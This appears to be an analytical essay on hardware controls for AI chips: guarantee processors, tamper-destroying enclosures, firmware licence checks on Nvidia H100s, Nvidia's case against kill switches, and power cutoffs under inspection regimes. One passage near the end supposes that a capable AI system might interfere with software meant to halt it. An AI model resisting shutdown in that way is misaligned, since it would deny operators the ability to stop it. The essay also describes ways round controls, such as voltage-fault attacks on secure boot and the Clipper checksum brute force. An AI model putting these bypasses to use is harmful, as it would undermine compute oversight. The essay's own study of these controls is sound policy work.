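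The gateway makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but doesn't directly prevent the work. Cutting the link would isolate the accelerators but leave them running. The design also depends on someone watching the building for hidden connections. *A system overview for near-term low-trust AI compute verification*, which proposes a retrofit from off-the-shelf parts, also requires guards, access controls and inspections. Such schemes could suit a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but they do nothing about a smuggled chip, which has already left the guarded building.

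### The cost of encryption

An attacker can reach the wires that carry data out of a secure enclosure, so the interlock would encrypt that data. Encryption would also let the guarantee processor control which accelerators work together. Each guarantee processor would create a random key for its outgoing data and send the key, also encrypted, only to approved recipients. An authority could decide which recipients to approve. If it withheld approval from a chip, the chip would still run but could no longer exchange usable data with the others, so it could not take part in any large training run.

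Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 using AES-GCM, a standard method that hides data and reveals any change to it. Encrypting a byte takes 14 rounds of about four operations, or roughly 50 in total. Checking that nobody has altered it adds half as much again, for about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would use is

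share = (bytes per second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second, which gives about 3%. The link to memory carries 3 terabytes a second, which gives 11%. PCIe carries 128 gigabytes a second, which gives 0.5%. (Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the result they state is the right one for 128 gigabytes.)

These are rough figures for computing power, energy or board space, and dedicated encryption circuits could lower them. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. By that standard, encrypting PCIe traffic is easy to justify. Encrypting NVLink would probably take a regulation, and encrypting memory would take high-level political support.

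The size of the enclosure determines which of these overheads apply. If it surrounds the whole package, traffic between the die and its memory stays inside, which avoids the 11% overhead. An enclosure around a whole rack also removes the need to encrypt NVLink traffic.

If even 3% were too much, the processors could authenticate a random sample of the data blocks and attach fake signatures to the rest. An attacker who changed a block wouldn't know whether that block was authenticated. This saves most of the work, but the data stays readable and each alteration has some chance of going unnoticed.

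The H100 figures are also becoming outdated. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link between its 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs, including NVLink. Nvidia evidently expects customers to accept the overhead. However, this encryption could hinder a third-party interlock, because the traffic passing through it would already be encrypted with keys it doesn't have. The interlock could still cut the chip off, but it would need Nvidia's cooperation to count operations or inspect a workload, and a separate part was supposed to avoid that dependence.

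### What holds the two parts together

An unmodified accelerator doesn't need a guarantee processor to run, so if an attacker removes the processor and reconnects the wires, the chip will work as it did when it left the factory. A retrofitted control is therefore effective only if removing it is detectable or destroys the chip.

If a treaty includes regular inspections, it may be enough for tampering to be detectable. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with seals and round-the-clock cameras of the kind that nuclear inspectors use. Some old seals turned out to be breakable, but it would be much harder to break thousands of them in a monitored building without anyone noticing. The enclosure has to react to tampering if it is to protect against smugglers and those who openly break the treaty.

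The usual sensor is a conductive mesh, a fine track that winds back and forth through the enclosure wall. A monitor constantly measures its resistance or capacitance, and a drill that cuts or disturbs the track changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, and sudden changes in voltage or temperature. Petrie and Aarne would let several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker couldn't prevent it by disabling one.

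Radio offers a way to protect a larger space. The system in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) sends a signal around the inside of a case and measures what comes back as a fingerprint of the interior. A large enough change in the fingerprint sets off an alarm. Petrie and Aarne caution that the detection tests used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) combines the method with a panel that can electronically change how it reflects radio waves.

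Enclosures that react to tampering have a long history in banking and cryptography. In April 2025, four devices sold by IBM and Private Machines held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM module had been broken. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. According to jonathan h, who advertised the company's jobs on the forum LessWrong, they should also stop attackers from disabling controls on the chip itself, so an enclosure could protect a built-in control as well as a separate one. Petrie and Aarne think a national government could probably get through the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

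A security module can respond to tampering by erasing its secrets, since those are what a thief wants. But someone who steals an AI chip wants its computing power, so erasing a key stops them only if the chip can't compute without that key.

Designers can derive the key to the accelerator's encrypted firmware from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves the mesh in each enclosure's wall with slightly different electrical properties, and a circuit can turn those differences into a number that serves as the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh, so the circuit computes the wrong number and the firmware stays locked. This needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so designers would probably add an active sensor. A more serious weakness is that all chips of one model can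 run the same firmware. An attacker who obtains a single unencrypted copy, perhaps from a disloyal employee at the chipmaker, could use it on every chip of that model.

With component pairing, the accelerator and the guarantee processor each hold a key, and the accelerator won't start until the processor proves that it is the correct one. A thief who swaps in another processor therefore can't start the accelerator. But the accelerator has to perform this check, so its maker must add it to the firmware or the die. The control is then only as strong as the chip's security hardware, and it's no longer independent of the chipmaker.

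What remains is to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne list three methods:

- **Capacitors.** They charge during normal operation and, on an alarm, send a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip. They need no change to the die, which makes them suitable for a retrofit.
- **Antifuses.** The designer scatters thousands or millions of these one-way links through the die, and the chip works only while they are in the right pattern. An alarm sets them permanently to the wrong one. This is highly effective, but nobody can add it to a finished chip.
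- **Nanothermite.** A reactive layer on the chip's surface burns out the circuits beneath. The method is experimental, and although the circuits wouldn't have to change, the layer would occupy the surface through which the chip sheds its heat.

The capacitors may have lost their charge by the time a thief opens a chip that has been in storage. A battery would help, but a thief could wait for that to run down too. To prevent this, a retrofitted enclosure would have to disable the chip before the enclosure's own power ran out, so it would also disable a spare chip that an honest owner had left in a warehouse for too long.

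*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reports eight trials of a cruder method, which uses small commercial explosives to destroy the chip. The test chip was the Nvidia P100, an accelerator from 2016. Four trials destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three failed or gave an unclear result. The talk calls the method reliable when the charge is properly placed, but eight trials, each with a different arrangement, are weak evidence for that. A person set off each charge, so the trials did not test whether a sensor would detect an intruder in time. Any product would also need permits for storage and transport, and data centre operators would probably be reluctant to install thousands of explosive charges.

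False alarms would be expensive with any of these methods. If 1% of sealed units destroyed themselves by mistake each year, a cluster of 16,000 single-chip units would lose 160 accelerators.

### Heat and repairs

Security modules give off little heat, but an Nvidia B200 has to shed up to 1,200 watts through any enclosure around it. An enclosure that runs between the chip and its cooler needs a very thin wall that conducts heat well, while one that also contains the cooler needs a way to carry the heat out through the wall.

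Air cooling needs openings, which let in tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that air can pass through but a straight probe can't, and using radio sensing to detect any change in the foam's shape. Liquid cooling looks easier to seal. The coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no pipe would run from the outside to the chip. Petrie and Aarne report no tests of these suggestions at 1,200 watts.

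Repairs may be the harder problem. Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 accelerators, gives a rough idea of the scale. If hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, there were about 363 hardware interruptions, or 0.15 per accelerator per year. At that rate, a sealed unit with one accelerator would have a fault every six or seven years, a sealed tray of four about every 20 months, and a sealed rack of 72 every 33 days.

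Many interruptions need no repair because the fault clears when someone restarts the machine. Some faults arise in cables and switches that could stay outside the enclosure. If one in ten interruptions required someone to open the unit, the rack would need opening about once a year and the single-chip unit almost never. The run took place in 2024 on older hardware, so the rates for current racks may be quite different.

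Large enclosures are quicker to develop, because they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack instead of being fitted to a particular chip. They also remove the need for most of the encryption. But they have to be opened more often, and every authorised opening is a chance to disguise tampering as maintenance. An attacker who breaches one enclosure also gains 72 accelerators rather than a single one.

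Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open the enclosure, and to seal in spare accelerators that take over when others fail. That should work in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches. It would be harder with Google's TPUs, which pass data to their neighbours in a grid, so one failed chip disrupts the routes around it. If one in ten of the hardware interruptions in the Llama 3 estimate meant a failed accelerator, a rack of 72 would lose five or six over five years. Six spares would add about 8% to the accelerators the owner has to buy, which is already more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think a regulation could justify.

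## The case for using the security hardware chips already have

Security blocks need a new die, and a guarantee processor needs an enclosure that can handle a 1,200-watt chip. Some researchers would accept a weaker control if it could be ready sooner. Every H100 already contains small security processors that keep it from starting until its firmware passes a check. The chip's maker could use a firmware update to add a check for a valid licence, including on chips already sold.

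### Three proposals from 2024

RAND's working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, and CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* appeared in January 2024. Later that year, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* made their broad idea specific. The three proposals are closely related. Petrie acknowledges advice from Kulp and from Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS report and later worked with Petrie on flexHEG.

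In a RAND paper, Kulp and colleagues look for technical features that could justify exempting a chip from export controls. One is offline licensing, their name for running chips on renewable licences. They consider several ways to measure how much a chip has been used. They worry most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

CNAS proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date, and could also require an operating licence for that particular chip. CNAS expected to introduce this in stages. A firmware version could go onto chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling, as an extra precaution. Later chips would at first show evidence of tampering and eventually resist it. CNAS estimated that leading firms would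 need between 18 months and four years of serious work to develop adequate hardware security.

No chipmaker is publicly known to have released licensing firmware for an AI accelerator since then. In December 2024 CNAS was still asking the government to fund the research and to reward companies for it with looser export rules. In May 2025 *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, described offline licensing as something for the future. Proposals at the policy event *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* also included periodic licence renewal. Petrie had moved on to the embedded off-switch by then.

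### Petrie's firmware design

Each licence in Petrie's design is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains an allowance of clock cycles, the ID of the chip it is for, and an ID of its own. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100 PCIe card (2022), the H100 runs at 1.125 to 1.755 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last roughly seven to ten days of continuous use. A cycle count is a better measure of how long a chip has been on than of how much work it has done, but Petrie only wants to turn chips on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles.

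The firmware looks for a licence when the chip starts and again whenever the allowance runs out. It checks that the licence names this chip, has a sensible allowance (not a negative number, for example), carries the regulator's signature, and has a higher ID than any licence the chip has used before. If the licence passes, the firmware records the ID and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down clock cycles much as Petrie's later off-switch counts down operations.

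The rising IDs prevent a licence from being reused, as the nonce does in Petrie's later design, because a used licence's ID is no longer high enough. The chip doesn't have to send out anything random, so its owner can collect several licences in advance, by email if necessary. But if a regulator stopped issuing licences in an emergency, an owner with a year's supply could keep running the chip for a year. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

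**Secure boot** keeps an attacker from replacing the firmware with a version that doesn't require a licence. It also protects the regulator's public key, which Petrie stores in the firmware. Without secure boot, a chip's owner could replace that key with their own and sign as many licences as they liked.

But Nvidia has already signed years' worth of firmware with no licence check, and secure boot would let an owner reinstall it. **Rollback protection** prevents this by storing a minimum version number in secure memory. The number can go up but never down, and the chip rejects any firmware below it. The factory can set the number on new chips, but the owner of a chip already in use has to install the update and raise the number.

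The regulator then needs evidence that the owner did so. Petrie suggests attestation, in which the chip reports its own state and signs the report with a private key that only that chip has. He isn't sure whether today's reports include the number. If they don't, the maker would have to add it.

Smugglers have no reason to install such an update. Petrie suggests requiring it for warranty coverage or for easier approval of future purchases. Either requirement could persuade a company that expects to keep buying chips legally, but would do little about chips that have already disappeared. Among chips already sold, firmware licensing therefore mostly covers those whose owners cooperate.

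**Secure memory** holds the record of used licences. If that record were in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the memory, use up a licence, then restore the old copy and use the same licence again. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the old copy would have a valid signature too. The chip's ID needs the same protection, because an owner who could rewrite it could give thousands of chips the same ID and run them all on one licence.

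Petrie would keep the record in eFuses, tiny links on the die that the chip can permanently alter. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one, a chip with 100 would need licences that last about 18 days each to cover five years. Turning the chip off also erases the rest of the current licence, so a chip that lost power once a week would use up its 100 eFuses in under two years. Longer licences would save eFuses only if the power stayed on. If there isn't enough secure memory, Petrie would instead have the chip send out a nonce and request fresh permission every time it starts.

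He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with deployment possible within a year. He thought the change was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. But he had no access to the chips' internal designs. His evidence that the H100 is suitable was a short passage in a product brief that mentions secure boot and rollback protection. He inferred that the chip must have secure memory because rollback protection requires it.

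The design also doesn't specify how the firmware would halt the chip. According to the PCIe card's brief, the H100 has circuits that halve its clock speed when it is 2°C over its maximum operating temperature and shut it down at 5°C over. The brief describes these circuits only as protection against heat, so it's unclear whether a licence check could use them.

### The security processors on Nvidia's chips

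Nvidia has added security hardware over several generations, as *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes. The V100 checked that nobody had altered its firmware. The T4 encrypted the firmware to make flaws harder to find. Boards of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, gained a separate microcontroller that could also reject firmware Nvidia had withdrawn. Hopper, the H100's generation, has a root of trust on the die, which is the hardware that must work correctly for all the other security checks to be reliable.

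On Hopper and the newer Blackwell chips, that hardware is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how the chip starts. When the power comes on, the FSP runs unchangeable code from read-only memory. The driver, the software on the host computer that operates the accelerator, then gives the FSP the location and signature of the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, the FSP starts that firmware, which checks and starts the code for another processor, the GPU System Processor.

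A licence check could run on the GPU System Processor. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of this processor as having access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers, so it should have many ways to stop the chip from working. They add that the security code on Nvidia's control processors appears to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. Since the driver supplies part of the firmware every time the chip starts, Nvidia could perhaps deliver the check in an ordinary driver update. But the chip would also have to reject old versions of that firmware, or the owner could avoid the check by reinstalling an older driver.

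The FSP can also change the chip's configuration without new firmware. These settings, which Nvidia calls "knobs", control things such as error correction and the links between accelerators. Some of their values are stored on the board and take effect the next time the chip starts. A licensing switch would have to work differently from a knob, because owners are supposed to be able to change knobs but must not be able to change the record of used licences.

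The unique ID that Petrie's design requires already exists. Nvidia burns a private key into the fuses of each H100, and the chip can use this key to prove its identity. According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys every other copy of the key. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that both chip generations run only firmware signed by Nvidia, so no regulator could install a licence check without Nvidia's help.

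### The security chip on the board

The passage that Petrie relies on attributes the H100's secure boot to "the CEC device", a separate microcontroller that Nvidia introduced with Ampere and that sits on the circuit board beside the accelerator. If the whole licensing scheme depended on this part, an attacker could try replacing it with one that approved everything. The scheme would then have the main weakness of a separate control, but not the protective enclosure that such a control is supposed to have.

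An answer on Nvidia's developer forum describes the H100's start-up sequence. The CEC, "if present", starts first and checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's read-only code then checks the same firmware again. Nvidia has both because the CEC controls the flash memory where the board stores its firmware, which makes it the natural place to check updates. An attacker who replaced the CEC would still have to get past the FSP's check.

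When Nvidia couldn't get enough CEC chips for its Ampere boards, it began selling versions of the A100 and five other products without them. According to its *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these versions lack firmware attestation, updates through the server's management channel, and key revocation, which lets a board stop accepting firmware signed with a withdrawn key. They keep secure boot and rollback protection. This suggests that, on those boards at least, the accelerator itself could provide the two firmware protections that Petrie's design needs.

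Those were older chips. On the H100, according to the forum answer, the GPU System Processor signs the attestation report, so that function no longer depends on the CEC. It is less clear whether key revocation still does. Revocation would matter if someone stole the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware, because chips that couldn't revoke the key would accept any firmware the thief signed with it.

Whether firmware licensing counts as a built-in control therefore depends on where Nvidia keeps two records, the minimum firmware version and the used licence IDs. If both are in eFuses on the die and the licence check also runs there, licensing is a built-in control, and replacing the CEC gains an attacker little. If either record is in the CEC or the board's flash memory, an attacker could restore an earlier state by replacing or rewriting that part. Public descriptions of the H100 suggest the first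 arrangement for secure boot, but they don't establish where the licence record would be kept, since it doesn't exist yet.

### Hardware that customers had to unlock

Computer companies have sold chips with licensed functions before, and Intel's attempts are the best known. Around 15 years ago, buyers of its Pentium G6950 could buy a code that unlocked extra cache and Hyper-Threading, which lets each processor core work on two tasks at once. TechRadar describes the reaction from the press and enthusiasts as swift and hostile, and Intel soon dropped the scheme.

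Intel tried again with its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Under a programme called Intel On Demand, customers could pay to activate circuits that were already on the chip. TechSpot lists six features sold this way, including QuickAssist, which speeds up encryption and compression. Intel archived the programme's public code on 10 November 2025. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't support On Demand, and suggests that its unpopularity is the likely reason.

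These schemes show that a chipmaker can put licensed functions into a mainstream server processor. They are weak evidence about shutdown, because an unlicensed Xeon lacked some extras but still worked as a processor. They also failed commercially, so they show little about how well such a lock would resist a determined attacker. Intel's Management Engine, a small processor included with many of its CPUs, is a closer match in purpose. Petrie and Aarne mention that Intel has used it for theft protection and for licensing features.

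TechRadar attributes the failures to buyers expecting everything the hardware can do when they pay for it, and seeing software licences as separate. Nvidia already sells the H100 PCIe card with a five-year software subscription that customers have to activate, but that licence covers a suite of AI programs. A licence for the chip itself would probably annoy customers as Intel's schemes did.

Petrie and CNAS both suggest that governments could, in return, let companies sell chips with these controls to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Such a customer might prefer a chip that needs a licence over having no chip, and Nvidia would gain a sale. An American cloud company can buy the same chip without a licence check, so the control would only inconvenience it.

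### One check in one place

Petrie accepts that someone with physical access to the chip could interfere with the few checks that firmware licensing depends on. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common method is to replace the firmware and cause a voltage fault at the exact moment secure boot checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly pass, and the attacker's firmware then runs without requiring a licence.

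Designers can make this harder by repeating important steps and comparing the results, and Nvidia reports that it added countermeasures against such faults in the generations before Hopper. But Nvidia developed the H100's security features for confidential computing, where the adversary is the server's operator. Although the operator has access to the machine, as a chip's owner would under licensing, Nertney says the H100's protections aren't meant to cover sophisticated physical attacks. CNAS likewise warns that commercial security features generally aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

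Petrie replies that an attacker who wants to train a large model has to unlock thousands of chips. A delicate attack that needs expensive equipment and sometimes fails may be practical for one chip but not for 10,000. He would add unannounced inspections and a second meter to catch tampering with the first. The argument about scale is reasonable against attacks that someone has to carry out by hand on each chip, but its strength depends on what each attack costs.

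Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the RAND and CNAS proposals, points out that a single flaw in the firmware would be present in every chip that runs it. He expects a hostile state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws, and try to steal the source code. Once the state found a way round the licence check, it could use the same method on every chip without laboratory work on each one. He argues that a control should at least make the attacker's costs rise in proportion to the number of chips.

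Petrie also sees this danger, and wants independent testers to attack the firmware before its release and rewards for anyone who reports a flaw afterwards. Nvidia could then publish a corrected version, and regulators could refuse new licences to anyone who hadn't installed it. That would push owners whose chips still need licences to update, but an owner who had already used the flaw to switch off the check could ignore both the update and the regulator.

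## The case against any shutdown control in the hardware

Most of the designs so far depend on help from the chip's maker, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, thinks none of them should exist. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made the company's case in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia objects to any shutdown control in the hardware, wherever it is placed.

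### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". It compares this to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. Nvidia accepts remote wiping on phones because the owner chooses and controls that feature.

Nvidia also calls the switch a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of safeguards, so that one flaw can't bring down the whole system. A switch that overrides every layer would be very useful to hackers, and Nvidia points out that its processors are used in critical equipment, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, DNA sequencers and supercomputers. It adds that such switches would damage trust in American technology.

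Most of that list falls outside the proposals, which mainly concern accelerators in data centres. Nvidia also treats a secret backdoor and an openly announced licence check as the same thing. Few supporters of licensing would dispute its argument that no secret backdoor is a good one, since they publish their designs and buyers would know about the check.

The objection that owners lose control of their chips is harder to answer. Supporters want the shutdown control to be beyond the owner's reach because smugglers would turn it off if they could. Owners of Nvidia's chips already lack full control, since an H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. But an H100 would keep working if Nvidia disappeared. Honest owners have good reason to object to a chip that needs a current licence to run, because it would stop when its last licence expired.

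### The H20 dispute and what Nvidia did next

Nvidia was responding to two governments at once. A week earlier, China's cyber regulator had summoned the company over the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia designed to stay within US limits on exports to China. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

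It may have had Representative Bill Foster's proposals in mind. Reuters had reported his claim that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed with him. He was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. But he proposed this startup lock as a new feature, so his remarks don't show that the H20 already had one.

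Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company had said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if the US government hadn't halted H20 sales, which were about to resume. Nvidia published its post in English and Chinese. It had to convince Chinese buyers that its chips contained no switch and persuade Washington not to require one.

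The dispute partly supports Nvidia's point about trust, because suspicion alone got the company summoned. However, Nvidia says the H20 had no switch. If that's true, leaving one out didn't prevent the suspicion, because a buyer who can't inspect the die has to take the maker's word on whether it contains a switch.

Nvidia's position on tracking has since changed considerably. In May 2025 chief executive Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Fortune quotes him joking that nobody would put a two-ton Grace Blackwell system in a backpack. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced opt-in software for managing fleets of accelerators. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reports that the software could track the chips' locations and that Nvidia again denied having a kill switch. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence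 Platform* (2026) reports that the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for foreign companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Three days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

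In its 2025 post, Nvidia approved of software that runs with "the user's knowledge and consent". A cloud company that has to run Fleet Intelligence knows about the software, but its consent doesn't mean much. Nvidia may be willing to go further. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act. All of this concerns locating chips, and Nvidia hasn't announced a way to shut them down.

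### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical evidence is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts the episode in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). AT&T had announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to the Clipper chip, which used a cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA).

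Clipper was supposed to keep calls secret from everyone except the police. The chips encrypted each call with an 80-bit key. To start a call, a chip also had to send a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, made up of:

- the chip's 32-bit serial number;
- the call's 80-bit key, encrypted with a second key that belonged to that chip alone;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number for testing whether the block was valid.

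The chip encrypted the whole block with a key that all Clipper chips shared. Police with a warrant could intercept the block, decrypt it and read the serial number. They would then ask two separate agencies for their shares of that chip's own key. Combining the shares gave them the chip's key, which they used to decrypt the call's key and then the call.

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid block, a rule meant to make sure that people sent the block. The NSA had given Blaze a plug-in card with a closely related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He altered blocks, watched which ones the card accepted, and worked out that it relied entirely on the checksum. The receiving chip could not check the rest of the block because it did not have the other chip's serial number or secret key.

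A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could feed random blocks to their own chip until it accepted one, which took about that many tries. They could then send that block to the other person, whose chip would accept it and let the call go ahead. Police who intercepted the call would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. Blaze, who first described the attack in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), later called this search "a very low barrier even in 1993".

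The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control while keeping all of Clipper's encryption, and it didn't give outsiders access to their calls. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the chip had met its basic objective of secure calls that police could tap with legal authority. Calls were still secure after Blaze's attack, but police could count on tapping only people who made no effort to avoid a wiretap, and those were probably not the people they most wanted to hear.

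Blaze's result is weak support for Nvidia's claim that hackers would exploit a kill switch. It is a better warning to people who want the switch, because a smuggler trying to keep a chip running is in the same position as the caller. Guessing a licence would be far harder than Blaze's attack, though, because forging a signature takes about 2^80 steps even on the small elliptic curve behind Petrie's size estimate, or 18 billion billion times as many as Blaze needed.

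Blaze got round Clipper's tamper-resistant hardware without opening the chip. He did it through the card's normal interface, because the rule that the hardware enforced was weak. A similar mistake in the licensing rule would leave Petrie's design open to attack even with 10,000 security blocks, and a guarantee processor open to attack even in the best enclosure available. The government had also classified the details of Clipper's access field, so outside researchers couldn't look for the mistake until they had the hardware.

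Nvidia has a point when it says that Clipper created "centralized vulnerabilities". Critics asked at the time how the government would protect its database of keys, and the same question applies to whoever signs licences for chips. A thief with Clipper's keys could have listened to private calls without anyone noticing. A stolen licence-signing key exposes nobody's data, and owners notice at once if their chips stop. But stopping a hospital's computers does harm immediately, while a stolen recording may never be used.

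Clipper's sales support Nvidia's argument better than Clipper's security flaw does. AT&T was the first and only company to make a full product with the system. Its devices cost more than $1,000 each, and the government had promised to buy a large number of them. Customers had alternatives because Clipper was voluntary and software encryption was becoming practical. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives, so they might accept a licence they dislike, at least until a rival offers a comparable chip without one.

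### One point of failure or many

An attacker who compromises a shutdown control could keep chips running when they should stop, or stop chips that should be running. Nvidia's examples mostly concern the second failure, and adding more locks to a chip does little to prevent it.

Independent blocks do help with the first kind, because an attacker who corrupts one of them gains almost nothing. If the chip relies on a single firmware check or guarantee processor, an attacker who corrupts it can run the whole chip without restriction.

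Extra blocks slightly increase the risk of wrongful shutdown, because a fault in any block that the chip needs can halt it. All the blocks also depend on the same authoriser for licences. If a cyberattack or a political dispute stopped the authoriser from issuing them, every block on every chip would run out of licences. A firmware check or a guarantee processor that needed licences would stop for the same reason. Nvidia's charge is therefore right about the authoriser wherever the control sits. How several parties might share the authoriser's role is a question about who holds the keys.

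Whether the chip receives "off" commands or licences to keep running matters more than whether the control is built in or added as a separate part. If many chips obey an "off" command and trust the same key, anyone who steals that key can shut them all down in seconds. A licence can only add permission, so someone who steals the signing key from Petrie's authoriser can keep chips running that should have stopped, but can't take away permission that a chip already has. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to cut off the supply of licences until the existing ones ran out. With day-long licences, owners would have up to a day to respond.

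Two of the designs partly lose this advantage because they also accept new instructions. Anyone who could sign rules for a guarantee processor could write one that halts the accelerator. Someone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could sign firmware that never finishes starting up, although the chip's owner would still have to install it. The firmware danger already exists today, even without a licence check on the chip.

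The built-in design can fairly be called permanent. Petrie's blocks have the authoriser's public key fixed in their circuits, so if the authoriser lost the matching private key, nobody could license those chips again. If the licensing were in firmware instead, an update could replace a lost key as long as Nvidia still had its own signing key. A faulty network card or interlock is even easier to fix, because an authorised technician can replace it. But a sealed enclosure that destroys the chip is the most permanent design, and a false alarm would do more damage than any lost key.

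### Stopping machines from outside the chip

Someone who opposes hardware switches can still want a way to stop a dangerous AI system. A data centre's operator already has several. Software can end a job, a technician can unplug a server, and staff can cut power to the whole building at the main electrical controls.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central software system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whereas a chip that has just received a day-long licence would keep running for a day. To stop the chip within 35 seconds by withholding licences, the authoriser would have to issue a new one at least every 35 seconds. A million chips with 10,000 separately licensed blocks each would need about 290 million signatures a second. A firmware scheme with one licence per chip would need only about 29,000 a second, but a network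 fault lasting little more than half a minute could then stop every chip.

An AI system as capable as the one Ma and Forzani assume might interfere with the software meant to halt it. Stopping a job in software also leaves the chips ready for the next one. The operator can deal with both problems by cutting the power, since no program can run without it. This includes disconnecting the batteries and backup generators that data centres keep for power cuts.

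International agreements could use the same method. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches. It describes a system in which every AI accelerator is kept in a building monitored by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. If the inspectors can't establish what some of the hardware is doing, the operator turns it off and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. That rule comes from an agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. If doubts remain, the operator cuts power to the whole site from a single point.

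Koopmanschap and Barten call this last step, cutting the power, reliable, and that seems right for an inspected building. It requires no trust in the chip, its maker or anyone's signing key. It is also a single point of failure, but data centres have always had this one, and the operator can turn the power back on.

Physical inspection could start sooner than most hardware controls. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the other methods Scher and Thiergart examine need years of research. If an agreement gave inspectors that much access, a switch on the chip would mostly save labour. It might reduce the number of inspectors needed and allow permitted work to continue while they investigated.

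### Chips that nobody can reach

Cutting the power to AI chips works only if someone knows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had looked only for large data centres, so a wider search would find more. It had also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

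According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The smuggler in CNAS's example bought 2,400 chips, which would need about 2.4 megawatts if they used as much power as H100s.

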